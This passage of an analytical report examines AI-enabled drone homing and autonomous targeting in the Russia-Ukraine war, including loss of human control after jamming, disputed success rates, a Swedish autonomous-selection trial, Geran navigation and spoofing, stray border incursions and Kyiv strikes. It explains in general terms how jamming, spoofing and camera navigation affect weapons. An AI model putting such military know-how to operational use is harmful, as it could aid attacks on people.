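Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, describes this change in detail in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that drown out radio signals within about 200 to 300 metres. A pilot can therefore have a good picture for almost the whole flight, then lose the signal just before the drone reaches its target. Larger jammers cover much wider areas, and Ukraine's own jamming often disrupts Ukrainian drones too. Hills and buildings also block the signal, especially when a drone flies low.

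Even a working link can be too slow. Bondar reports delays of two to three seconds, in which a lorry travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves about 28 to 42 metres. The pilot is then steering towards a place the lorry has already left. An onboard tracker avoids the problems of both signal loss and delay because it gets its images directly from the camera.

Ukrainian companies sell this function as an add-on module for drones that other firms build. When one of them, The Fourth Law, gave CSIS a demonstration, the pilot found a moving lorry on the video and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the lorry, and the software took over the flying. Drone makers described another module, the VGI-9, as one of the most widely used. After locking the VGI-9 onto a target, the pilot can make small corrections to the drone's course if the link still works.

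The VGI-9 also has a mobility function that holds a drone's height, speed and direction while it crosses a jammed zone. The pilot can take over again on the other side, but still has to find and mark a target. Homing after the link fails is more serious for human control because the drone can explode without anyone regaining contact.

Some drones instead avoid radio jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, although Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* notes that cables have trade-offs too. While the cable is intact, the operator can still see the drone's video and intervene late in the attack. With a radio-controlled drone that relies on homing, the operator loses both abilities whenever the radio fails.

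### What the operator can no longer do

| Situation | While the link works | After the link is lost |
|---|---|---|
| The operator marked the wrong object | The operator can abort | The drone attacks that object |
| The tracker switches to another object | The operator may notice and abort | Nobody sees the switch |
| A civilian comes close, or a soldier surrenders | The operator can abort | The attack continues |
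| The drone is heading for the wrong part of the target | The operator can make small corrections on some drones | The software's aim stands |
| The attack ends | The last images suggest whether it hit | The crew needs another drone or an observer to find out |

A soldier could realistically try to surrender during a drone attack. Bondar begins her study with a captured Russian soldier who recalls seeing only drones, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until he surrendered. In such a battle, the only person able to see a soldier raise his hands may be someone watching the drone's video on a screen, and that person can no longer see him once the drone loses its link.

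Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* reports that the drones fly the last 100 to 1,000 metres by themselves. At an assumed speed of 25 metres a second, this takes 4 to 40 seconds. In 40 seconds, someone walking covers about 55 metres, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than 500. The maker of another module, ZIR, told CSIS that its software can operate autonomously up to 3 kilometres away, a distance that would take two minutes to cover at the same speed. By comparison, the SkyStriker operator with a working link was unable to respond for about 3.5 seconds.

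These times weaken the makers' argument that a homing munition is easier to control than an artillery shell. The argument depends on the abort command. Without it, a 40-second approach leaves more time for something to go wrong than a shell's 30-second flight. A shell lands in the same place wherever the vehicle goes. The drone still has the advantage of following a vehicle that drives away from a crowd, but it also follows one that drives into a crowd.

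Bondar told Nover (*In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*) that the common view in Ukraine is that a person must be able to intervene and stop a strike. Her own study describes drones that lock on from outside a jammer's range and continue without a human in the loop. After such a drone loses its link, nobody can stop the strike, so it cannot meet the standard she described to Nover. A person is still in the loop in the sense used here, because someone had to approve the attack, though that approval may be 40 seconds old.

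A designer could make the drone break off whenever the link fails. No attack would then continue unwatched, but any working jammer would protect its target, which is the problem homing was meant to solve. As a compromise, the drone could continue only if it loses the link within a few seconds of impact. A drone flying at 25 metres a second takes 8 to 12 seconds to cross the area around a small jammer, so a limit of that length would preserve much of the military benefit against small jammers and rule out a two-minute unwatched approach.

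### Where the figure of 70 to 80 per cent comes from

Ukrainian operators told Bondar that missions with small, cheap FPVs usually succeed only about 10–15 per cent of the time. Highly skilled operators usually reach 30–50 per cent. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation, including final homing, raises the success rate from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent.

The figures come from Bondar's interviews with dozens of Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. She writes that multiple interviewees from different organisations agreed the numbers were correct. Their agreement is some evidence, because they knew the front well, but some of them sell the modules, and several could be repeating the same estimate without having counted anything themselves. The study includes no trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without homing.

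The size of the improvement depends heavily on the comparison. Bondar summarises it as three to four times. A rise from 20 to 70 per cent is 3.5-fold, while a rise from 10 to 80 per cent is eightfold. The new rate is only about 1.4 to 2.7 times that of skilled pilots. Much of the benefit may therefore be that average pilots can now match or somewhat exceed what skilled pilots could already do.

The two rates may also count different sets of drones. The 10 to 15 per cent refers to missions, many of which presumably fail before the pilot sees a target. The 70 to 80 per cent is a rate of "target engagement", which could mean that it counts only drones that got far enough to lock on. To use invented figures, if 30 of every 100 hand-flown drones get far enough for the pilot to see a target, and 15 hit it, the success rate is 15 per cent of launches but 50 per cent of the drones that got that far.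 If homing raises the second rate to 75 per cent, about 23 of every 100 launches succeed. That is about 1.5 times as many as before, although comparing 15 per cent with 75 per cent would suggest a fivefold increase.

Bondar also reports that one or two drones can now do a job that used to take eight or nine. This may be the same estimate in another form rather than separate evidence, since an army needs an average of about eight launches per hit at a success rate of 12 per cent, and between one and two at 75 per cent.

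"Success" is also defined fairly loosely. According to CSIS, the drones will probably hit a tank or trench, but not necessarily at its weakest point. A hit may therefore damage a tank without destroying it. The most important figures for human control that are missing from Bondar's account are how often a drone hit something other than what the operator marked and how often the mark itself was wrong.

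In 2026 Ryan Tseng, the president of the American company Shield AI, said that munitions using its Hivemind software hit their targets at least 75 per cent of the time in real conflicts, according to Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*. This newer figure is close to Bondar's but adds little independent support, because Shield AI sells the software and was among the companies she interviewed.

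Merlin Hipp, the founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that its software identifies Russian targets with more than 80 per cent certainty. This is also a vendor's figure, but it measures something different, the software's confidence in its own label for an object. A drone could therefore miss or hit the wrong vehicle even with a score of 90 per cent. Even if the scores were accurate, labels with 80 per cent certainty would be wrong one time in five.

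### Homing does not correct a wrong mark

A higher success rate also applies to mistakes. Suppose that operators mark the wrong object 5 per cent of the time, and that a drone is equally likely to hit a right or a wrong mark:

wrong hits = launches × share of wrong marks × success rate

| 100 launches | 15 per cent success | 75 per cent success |
|---|---|---|
| Hits on correctly marked targets | 14.25 | 71.25 |
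| Hits on wrongly marked targets | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| Share of hits that are wrong | 5 per cent | 5 per cent |

Homing makes the drone more likely to hit the marked object, whether or not the operator should have marked it. The number of wrong hits therefore rises fivefold, but their share of all hits stays the same.

Better drones may harm more people by mistake, depending on how many an army launches. If it needs only 15 hits, it can launch 20 drones instead of 100 and should expect 0.75 wrong hits, the same as before. If it still launches 100, it should expect 3.75. An army that is short of soldiers and facing a larger opponent will probably launch as many as before.

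Homing may also reduce a harm that the table leaves out, from armed drones that fail to hit their target and come down elsewhere with their explosives. At a success rate of 15 per cent, 85 of every 100 drones fail to hit their target. At 75 per cent, only 25 fail. The difference hardly matters to civilians in open country, but in a town it could matter more than the wrong marks.

In practice, the share of wrong hits might be lower than 5 per cent when a pilot steers by hand, because the pilot sees the object grow on the screen and may recognise at the last moment that the "military lorry" is a delivery van. If pilots caught 40 per cent of wrong marks this way, about 3 per cent of their hits would be wrong. Nobody can make this check once a homing drone has lost its link, so its share would remain at 5 per cent.

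Operators may also make more mistakes when they mark targets from further away. According to CSIS, the distance at which the software can recognise and lock on to a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. This helps a drone lock on before it reaches a jammer. But at the same zoom, a vehicle at 1 kilometre looks less than a third as large as it does at 300 metres, and many FPVs still send low-resolution analogue video. If marking from a greater distance raised the error rate from 5 to 10 per cent, 75 hits would include 7.5 on the wrong target.

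Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in between 30 minutes and a day but, as with WB Group's "no training" terminal, that covers the controls and not how to recognise targets. Long flight training probably taught some target recognition, because trainees spent many hours looking at the ground through a drone's camera. An army that shortens the flying course may need to add a separate one on recognising targets.

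### The Bumblebee and the people who use such drones

In December 2025 the New York Times reporter C. J. Chivers described the Bumblebee, one of the more advanced drones of this kind. According to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), its maker is a secretive venture backed by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. After the Bumblebee locks on to a target, it can continue the attack even if it loses all contact with its operator, according to Charter97's *NYT* (2026), which draws on Chivers's article. Chivers describes a strike at Borysivka that a Bumblebee completed after losing contact.

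A completed strike like this is good evidence that homing works under jamming, but weaker evidence about human control. To judge the decision to attack, an investigator would want to know what the operator marked, how clear the picture was, and whether anything changed between the loss of contact and the explosion. Even with records like those Altmann proposes, the ground station would have the operator's mark but not the images from after contact was lost.

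The risk also depends on the target. A building marked by the operator will still be there a minute later, and the main risk is that someone has walked in. A mark on a moving vehicle becomes outdated more easily, because the vehicle can join a column, enter a village or disappear behind a similar one. Limiting attacks without a link to fixed objects would remove some of this risk, but it would exclude many of the targets for which homing is most useful.

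People who build and use these systems have different views of them. Newser's headline quotes the remark "Think We Created the Monster". A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, who uses the name Jack, was more matter-of-fact. He told Euromaidan Press that existing systems have "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and terminal guidance. He thinks a system that searches, identifies, decides and attacks without supervision would be extremely difficult to make reliable on a large scale.

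The soldiers Bondar interviewed mostly wanted a person involved because they did not trust the software. She told Nover that ethics is not Ukraine's first priority, and that there were still far too many mistakes and false positives. In one case, software classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but people who saw the error concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine.

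This is a practical reason for human control, and it may not last. If recognition software improves enough to stop endangering Ukrainian troops, soldiers who object only to its errors will have less reason to insist on approving each strike. Civilians might still be less safe than the troops by then. An army has a strong incentive to record cases where its own soldiers are misidentified and to correct those errors, but it may never learn that a drone without a link hit a civilian.

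### From marking an object to marking an area

An operator can also hand over only part of the choice of target. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones* describes a system that usually has one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. The operator sets a search zone, orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video, and can abort. The drones determine among themselves when each bomber should attack, based on its distance, battery and remaining bombs. They keep attacking until their software detects that the target is destroyed.

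Here the operator chooses the target but not the number of attacks on it, so the software has to determine when to stop. If it fails to detect that a vehicle is already burning, it may bomb the people who have come to help the crew. The operator can prevent this only while the link works.

In a trial in Sweden in January 2026, a drone went further and chose its own target. Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) reported in September that the drone had relied on a map drawn by people. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026) gives more detail. People defined the mission and its limits, and someone pressed a button to start it. The drone was a BAE Systems ALMA running software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. It flew over a snow-covered test range, detected several objects and ranked an armoured engineering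 vehicle as the most valuable. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive.

The drone in the Swedish trial dropped its weapon instead of diving into the target, so it was a bomber rather than a loitering munition. The trial's order of decisions still matters for loitering munitions. People marked an area and the kinds of target that counted, and the software then marked the vehicle, whereas in Ukraine an operator usually marks the vehicle before the drone homes on it.

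| | Homing after a human mark | The Swedish trial |
|---|---|---|
| What people choose | A particular object | An area and the limits of the mission |
| What the software chooses | The path to the object | The object and the path |
| What can make the attack wrong from the start | The operator misidentifies the object | The software misidentifies or misranks an object, or people set poor limits |

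A pilot stood by with a working link throughout the trial but did not intervene, so people were not removed as completely as the headlines suggested. If that pilot could have stopped the attack, a human was on the loop. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* advertises onboard target selection and autonomy without a continuous radio link. The trial supports the claim that the drone could select a target on its own, but it provides less evidence about how safe the same drone would be without a link or a standby pilot.

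The test range also made it easy to choose a target. An armoured vehicle stands out against snow, and the organisers could control which other objects were there. One successful strike is not enough to estimate an error rate, and choosing a target would be much harder on a road with refugees and military lorries. InternetUA notes that BAE Systems Bofors did not mention the strike in its press release about the three-day event, in which about 20 start-ups and technology companies took part.

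Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025) explains that NATO selected Scaleout, a company founded out of the university, for a defence innovation programme, so "NATO-backed" does not imply that NATO approved the weapon either. The Harpy already chooses radar targets inside an area, but the Swedish drone chose a vehicle, which is much easier to confuse with a civilian object.

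The ZIR module illustrates why this is harder. According to CSIS, its software can recognise infantry, tanks and artillery, but also civilian cars and minivans. An army has a reason to want these vehicles recognised, because soldiers use them too. But correctly labelling an object "minivan" does not establish that soldiers are in it. A person marking the target can at least consider where the minivan came from and what it has been doing. If software starts the attack whenever it detects a minivan in the zone, people have to decide when they draw the map whether to treat every minivan there as carrying soldiers.

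Drawing the attack area on a map can still be a serious decision. A planner might allow the drone to attack only tanks, for only half an hour, along a trench line that civilians left long ago. Those limits could lead to fewer wrong strikes than having a tired pilot mark blurred shapes near a town. As with the Harpy, this works only if the planner's information is still correct when the drone arrives.

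### How far such drones were in use by late 2026

Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million it contracted that year. Bondar told Breaking Defense that the real number might be much higher, and estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that neither side had used such drones at scale as of early June 2025.

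A year later, homing was better established. In *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, Valle (2026) reported in June that pilots in Ukraine still flew the drones by hand, while software recognised objects and steered the last part of the attack. Both sides now have FPV drones that can lock on to a target and pursue it. Kateryna Stepanenko, a researcher at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press that Russian operators still had to determine what the target was.

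Drones have become so numerous that even a small share with homing would be a large number. Ukraine allocated around 30 billion euros for 9 million drones in 2026, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. If the share with AI guidance were the same as in 2024, about 45,000 of them would have it. In September, Thomas (2026) reported in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, put drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95 per cent. His figure covers every kind of drone, including those that a pilot flies to impact, so it cannot be used to estimate how many attacks end without a link.

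It is less clear whether drones that choose their own targets are in use. The people Euromaidan Press interviewed agreed that no weapon could yet navigate and detect, select and attack targets entirely on its own. By 5 December 2026, Kryzhanivska was reporting that some Russian designs could find, select and strike targets without an operator, and that drones with an autonomous guidance system had hit Kyiv three days earlier. The later report is the better guide to what Russian drones can do. But autonomous guidance can mean only that a drone navigates without satellite signals, so the attack on Kyiv does not by itself show that the drones chose their targets.

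## Geran drones: long flights without a pilot and drones that went astray

It is hard to establish whether the drones that hit Kyiv on 2 December 2026 chose their own targets, but the Shahed-136, from which they descend, did not. Iran developed this propeller-driven flying wing, which is about 3.5 metres long, and Russia has used it against Ukraine since September 2022. Russia calls its version the Geran-2 and now builds it domestically. The first ones had no camera or datalink. A crew entered a route and final coordinates, launched the drone and had no further contact with it. At about 185 kilometres an hour, a flight of 1,000 kilometres takes nearly five and a half hours.

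The planner therefore made every decision before launch. An early Geran had no sensor that could detect a bus or a tank, so it could not mistake one for the other. It flew to a preset location and exploded there, regardless of who had arrived in the meantime. This made it useful mainly against fixed targets, such as power stations and buildings.

### Loitering munition or small cruise missile?

Strictly speaking, the early Geran is not a loitering munition, because it does not wait anywhere. Missile Matters would call it a missile, and Ukraine's military intelligence service now describes the newest model, the Geran-5, as a small cruise missile, according to NV's *Russian Geran-5 drone operates like miniature cruise missile*. *Geran-5 K5-K and Russia’s Bet on Susanin Jamming-Resistant Navigation* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that this jet-powered model has a cruising speed of more than 450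 kilometres an hour, a range of 1,000 kilometres and a payload of 90 kilograms.

Yet the newer drones can wait over an area. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes an attack on a Kyiv business centre in which one jet-powered drone circled at nearly three kilometres while another struck the building. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, says a jammed drone may keep searching for a target while it has fuel, according to Vlasti.net's summary of a Financial Times report. A drone that had flown 600 kilometres of a 1,000-kilometre range could fly for about 53 more minutes at 450 kilometres an hour, which is longer than a Switchblade 600's whole flight.

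The Geran family also shows the change from waypoint navigation to autonomous route control more clearly than most weapons. The early version followed a route set by a planner, but a drone that searches a city sets its own route, and fuel may be one of the few limits on where it goes.

### How a drone estimates its position

A satellite receiver calculates its position by comparing the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The error is usually a few metres and does not grow with distance flown. But the signals are very weak when they reach the receiver, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out.

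Motion sensors need no outside signal. They measure acceleration and rotation, and a computer adds up the acceleration to get speed, then adds up the speed to get distance. Every small mistake stays in the sum. Over a few minutes, a constant error in the measured acceleration has this effect:

position error = ½ × acceleration error × time²

A constant error of 0.001 metres per second squared in measured acceleration, about one ten-thousandth of gravity, puts the estimated position 45 metres out after five minutes and 180 metres out after ten. Over several hours the position error changes in a more complicated way, and errors in direction also matter a great deal. An aircraft flying one degree off course is 1.7 kilometres to one side after 100 kilometres and 8.7 kilometres after 500. These figures are illustrative and were not measured on a Geran.

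A drone can use a camera to remove the accumulated error. Its computer compares pictures of the ground with stored images whose coordinates are known, and a good match resets the position estimate. The error then grows again until the next match. The Ukrainian technology publication AIN and the research group Molfar Intelligence Institute point out that Tomahawk missiles had such a system in the 1980s.

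| Source of the estimate | How the error behaves | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Stays at a few metres while the signal is good | Jamming and spoofing |
| Motion sensors | Grows throughout the flight | Time, and a wrong starting position |
| Camera and stored images | Falls with each good match, then grows until the next | Darkness, cloud, snow, water, a changed landscape or a false match |

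A false match may be worse than no match. If the computer mistakes one housing estate for another, a small navigation error becomes a large one, and nothing makes the drone slow down or turn back.

### How a correct plan leads to the wrong building

When jamming blocks the satellite signal, the drone has to navigate with its other onboard equipment. If it has only motion sensors, the error in its estimated position grows from the last good satellite fix. Half a minute of jamming near the target may make little difference, but jamming throughout the last two hours of a flight could put the drone kilometres off target.

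Spoofing can be harder to detect because the computer still receives what looks like a good signal. Suppose a false signal makes the computer place the drone 2 kilometres east of its true position. The autopilot steers 2 kilometres west to compensate, and the drone explodes 2 kilometres west of its target:

point of impact = planned point − false shift

If the planner chose a power station but a false signal diverts the drone into a school, it's possible that neither the planner nor the crew that sent the signal chose the school. The planner is still responsible for the attack, because they launched an explosive weapon towards a city where such signals were likely.

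Drones have often missed in this way. On the night of 20 December 2024 Russia launched 113 drones. Ukraine shot down 57 and the other 56 went off course, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces down 57 enemy drones overnight, 56 veer off course*. Not all of the 56 necessarily carried warheads, because Russia also launches decoys. A week later, 11 of 24 drones disappeared from radar, probably because of jamming. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces down 13 Russian drones, 11 veer off course* identifies all 11 as simulators, which imitate attack drones. They caused no reported damage.

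### Drones that crossed borders

The most serious drone incursion of 2025 was into Poland on the night of 9 to 10 September, while Russia was attacking Ukraine with more than 400 drones. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, reported 19 violations of Polish airspace over about seven hours. Polish and Dutch fighters shot down three or four drones, and wreckage fell as far away as central Poland. Nobody died. Many of the drones were Gerberas, cheap Russian decoys that usually carry no warhead. The most visible damage was to a house in the village of Wyryki, but Polish journalists later reported that a missile from a Polish fighter had probably hit it.

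Russia's defence ministry said it had planned no targets in Poland. Belarus said jamming had sent drones off course and that it had warned its neighbours. US President Donald Trump suggested the incursion could have been a mistake, and Tusk replied that it was not. Poland requested consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, and within days NATO began an operation to strengthen air defences on its eastern side.

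On 13 September 2025 a Geran spent about 50 minutes in Romanian airspace. Romanian F-16 pilots followed it but did not fire, because of the risk to people below. The drone left towards Ukraine without causing damage. Romania protested to Russia, whose embassy in Bucharest called the incident a Ukrainian provocation.

Ukrainian drones have also strayed. In late March 2026, during Ukrainian attacks on Russia's Baltic ports, drones came down in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland. One hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, but nobody was hurt. Officials in the region treated the drones as strays rather than attacks, and Ukraine blamed Russian jamming. Intent was much less disputed than in the Polish case, because Ukraine had no plausible reason to attack countries that support it.

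### An accident or a test?

The number of drones over Poland, 19, is not enough to show whether they were sent there intentionally. If each of 400 drones had an independent 1 per cent chance of straying into Poland, about four should have done so, and 19 accidental crossings would be extremely unlikely. But the drones' errors were probably not independent. Several drones that fly past the same jammer can go astray together, and a mistake in one shared route can send a whole group across a border.

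The use of decoys is consistent with both a deliberate incursion and an accident. A government that wanted to test Polish defences without killing anyone might well send unarmed drones, but cheap decoys probably have poor navigation and are more likely to get lost. An accident seemed less likely to Polish officials because of how far the drones flew into Poland, how long the incursion lasted and the approach from Belarus. The route that a planner entered would be far better evidence, if investigators could recover it from a drone's memory.

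This uncertainty makes escalation more likely. A government may respond to a navigation error as if it were an attack, and the other side, knowing it planned no attack, may see the response as unprovoked. A state can also exploit the uncertainty by sending a few drones across a border, blaming jamming, and observing how quickly its neighbour reacts. If the neighbour does nothing, the state may send more next time.

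Air-defence crews have only minutes to act, while investigating the wreckage takes days. They can shoot down a drone without deciding whether it came on purpose, but this has its own risks, as the house in Wyryki showed. Poland has since proposed shooting down Russian missiles and drones while they are still over Ukraine, and NATO members are divided about it, according to a Politico report that Vlasti.net listed in early December 2026. Shooting earlier would prevent some crossings, but NATO crews would also be firing on Russian weapons that might never have left Ukraine, and Russia could treat that as entry into the war.

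Camera navigation may eventually make jamming a less believable excuse for stray drones. A drone that does not need satellites should stray less often, so a government would have better reason to ask why one had flown 100 kilometres into its territory. A false image match or a damaged camera could still send a drone off course by accident.

### Adding cameras, links and on-board guidance

By late 2025 Russia was fitting some Shahed-type drones with cameras and modems, which let operators change the route and evade defences in flight, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. Better antennas also made satellite navigation harder to jam.

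Ukraine's defences gave Russia another reason to change the design. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is now losing 95% of its Shaheds to Ukrainian interception*, Beskrestnov expected Russia to respond with more jet-powered drones. President Volodymyr Zelensky said Russia launched around 800 of them in late August 2026, according to Basmat (2026), *800 Russian jet-powered drones launched over 4 days*. They can reach 600 kilometres an hour, more than three times the speed of the propeller version. A faster flight also gives motion-sensor errors less time to grow, and the planner's information is less out of date when the drone arrives. At 450 kilometres an hour, a 1,000-kilometre flight takes about two hours and 13 minutes.

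Operators struggle to stay in contact with drones over such distances because radio signals do not travel far enough at low altitude. Russia had used Starlink satellite terminals, but SpaceX blocked unauthorised ones in early February 2026. Moroziuk says Russian drones now also relay signals to one another, starting from ground stations near the front or the Russian and Belarusian borders. Michael Bohnert, a researcher at RAND, compares this to several lines of people passing buckets of water towards a fire, so that a gap in one line does not stop the supply.

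The attack on the Inkom business centre in Kyiv used such a relay. Russian forces released video of the attack on 29 September, and Beskrestnov identified the drone that struck as a Geran-5. The second drone relayed the signal and filmed the result. With the relay, a distant operator could see a building in the capital and steer the drone into it. A source in Ukraine's defence ministry told Moroziuk that the drones were "operating essentially like FPV" drones.

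Drones that navigate by matching the terrain below also have less need for satellites and an operator. In October 2026 Beskrestnov said that the Geran-4 and Geran-5 could do this, according to NV's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation*. The system is called Susanin. It works better by day than at night, according to Lrytas' *Atnaujinti rusų „Geran-5“ turi vieną reikšmingą patobulinimą* (2026). That limit may not last, or may not matter over a well-lit city. Stanovych (2026), in *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground*, reports Beskrestnov's warning that Ukraine may have to darken its roads if camera-guided drones attack in large numbers at night. She also reports that Russia is studying navigation by the Earth's magnetic field.

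AIN and Molfar separate functions that news reports often combine. They write that Russia already uses drones and missiles that navigate without satellites, lock on to targets automatically and continue after losing contact with an operator. They cite Ukrainian intelligence for the claim that some designs search for and choose their own targets. Kryzhanivska's summary of their work presents that claim as fact, without naming intelligence as the source. The claim may well be true, but the public evidence for it is weaker than for camera navigation.

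### Kyiv, 1 to 3 December 2026

Daytime drone attacks on Kyiv became common in late August. According to Meduza's *Russia is wearing down Kyiv’s air defenses with near-daily drone attacks* (2026), people in the city were killed or injured on 16 of the first 24 days of September. UN monitors called the strikes of the first three days of December among the most intense on the capital since 2022, according to Vivdych's *Three days of daylight drones* (2026).

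Heins (2026), in *'Center of Kyiv burning' as Russian drones kill 10, including 16-year-old*, gives the toll for the first two days. On 1 December an attack killed five people and injured at least 63. On 2 December Russia launched 35 jet-powered drones during the day, almost all at Kyiv, and Ukraine's Air Force thought most were Geran-5s. They killed ten people, or nine by the mayor's count, and injured 59. The attack damaged nearly 40 residential buildings, the National Opera and the German embassy. On 3 December a drone hit the roof of a shopping centre in the Obolon district and killed at least four people, and another killed one person in a block of flats, according to Vlasti.net.

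Beskrestnov says jamming stops operators and satellite signals from guiding the drones, but no longer stops the drones themselves. The Ukrainian news agency УНН reports that two zones of electronic defence block satellite navigation and radio control over Kyiv. Drones that lose their intended target then strike wherever they are, according to *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen* (Stanovych, 2026). In the Financial Times account, Beskrestnov distinguishes between a standard program that keeps looking for a target and another that makes the drone strike anywhere.

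Other analysts think the strikes are more deliberate. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute told the Financial Times that more frequent strikes on central Kyiv suggest Russia has changed its tactics and is more willing to take risks. Before September, Russia rarely attacked the government and diplomatic quarter by day. Both explanations can be right, since a planner may send drones to the centre deliberately and accept that jamming will push some of them into whatever is nearby. The headquarters of Ukraine's security service, which a drone hit in early September, is only 300 metres from the opera house. A drone aimed at the headquarters again could have damaged the opera house after a fairly small error, although nobody has shown that this happened on 2 December.

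The reason for attacking in daylight is also uncertain. Ivan Luzghin, a Ukrainian analyst, counts about 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent at Kyiv by day within 48 hours. According to Kryzhanivska, he argues that Russia is using the city to calibrate camera guidance and studying the results in videos that residents post. He infers this from the timing and the type of drone. Cameras work better in daylight anyway, and Meduza describes a simpler purpose, exhausting the air defences and stopping normal life. Russia would probably study the results whatever its main reason for attacking.

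### What wreckage shows about the choice of target

Wreckage is good evidence of what a weapon was and what equipment it had, but not of why it came down on a particular street. Photographers found the jet engine of a Geran-5 in front of the German embassy on 2 December. Ukrainian intelligence has taken apart an upgraded Geran-5 and described its size and camera navigation.

The place of impact also doesn't always show what a drone was aimed at. Some of the damage on 2 December came from debris after Ukrainian defences hit a drone. Debris killed two people in the Holosiivskyi district, but where it fell is little evidence of which target the drone was approaching. A direct strike on an infrastructure facility in the Dniprovskyi district killed three. That strike fits an attack on coordinates that a planner chose beforehand, but an operator or software could also have selected the facility.

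A drone's onboard computer can help show how its target was chosen. AIN and Molfar write that simple, cheap computers are enough for camera navigation and for following an object that an operator has marked, but that software that finds and classifies possible targets benefits from more capable hardware. If investigators found only simple computers in the Gerans that hit Kyiv, Beskrestnov's "search for a target" could mean that the drone was looking for the stored image of the place it was sent to, in which case a human would still have chosen the target. If they found more capable computers, selection by software would be more plausible but not certain.

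The evidence is stronger for a different Russian drone, the Molniya. On 6 July 2026, one exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage reported that it had an experimental system for autonomous targeting, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). As with the Kargu-2 in Libya, the equipment does not show whether the drone used this capability in the attack. The findings also cannot be applied to the Gerans, which are much larger weapons with their own guidance.

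Shortly before these attacks, in September 2026, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* reported more cautiously that AI could help drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their routes, but could not yet fully replace the operator. Even so, an army that launches thousands of drones may accept software that selects targets badly and that no careful operator would trust. AIN and Molfar argue that the number of weapons would make up for an error rate of 25 per cent, but this is true only for the attacker. If 20 drones reached a city and a quarter selected the wrong object, five would attack something their planners had not meant to hit.

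### What a video link adds and what it takes away

| | No video link, fixed coordinates | Working video link | Link lost, on-board guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last human choice | A place, before launch | An object on the screen, up to the last seconds | A place, object or kind of target, before launch or before the link failed |
| If civilians arrive | Nobody can respond | The operator can steer away | Nobody can respond |
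| Effect of jamming | Can shift the point of impact | Can cut off the operator | The program may continue, search or strike elsewhere |
| Evidence of who chose | The planned coordinates | Video and commands | The plan, the software and any earlier commands |

A video link lets the operator reconsider during a flight that once allowed no changes. The operator can reject outdated intelligence, see a crowd or choose an empty part of a site, but the chance to do so ends before impact. At 450 kilometres an hour, a drone covers about 440 metres in the 3.5 seconds of the SkyStriker example. A signal relayed through several other drones may take longer, so the distance could be greater.

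The same link removes some limits of the early Geran, which could only be aimed at coordinates. Planners had to choose a fixed place, and commanders had hours or days to review it. With the link, an operator can choose a moving vehicle or a different building within seconds, perhaps without any legal review.

More human control also does not mean fewer civilian deaths if the operator wants to hit civilian buildings. In the business centre attack, the video link made the strike more accurate and made it harder to blame a navigation error. The footage helps investigators because it is evidence that someone steered the drone into the building.

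Ukraine therefore has good reason to jam the link, even though this can cut off the last person able to stop an attack. Jamming often made early Gerans miss, sometimes sending them into empty fields, but jamming a drone that keeps searching may only change where in the city it explodes. This is why Beskrestnov so strongly emphasizes shooting the drones down, for which Ukraine depends on imported missiles.

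## Altius and HX-2: failures in trials and at the front

Jamming sent many Gerans astray, but a munition can also fail because its catapult sticks or its motor does not start. From late 2025, journalists reported various problems with two heavily automated Western designs, the Altius and the HX-2. The Altius, from the American company Anduril, is a family of winged drones that crews can launch from the ground, a ship or an aircraft. Some versions carry a warhead. The HX-2, from the German company Helsing, is a 12-kilogram loitering munition with four electric motors and an advertised range of up to 100 kilometres.

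### Altius: two crashes and a withdrawal

In November 2025 a US military plane released an Altius over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to test whether the drone could fly and carry out surveillance. It nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. Shortly afterwards, a second Altius spiralled to earth in another test. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* relies on an Air Force test summary for both crashes and gives no cause for either. On the same day, the Pentagon announced that it would spend up to $50 million on more Altius drones.

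The evidence does not establish that AI caused the crashes, although OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, classes them as malfunctions of AI systems. Faulty software could make a drone dive, but so could a wing that failed to unfold or a dead battery.

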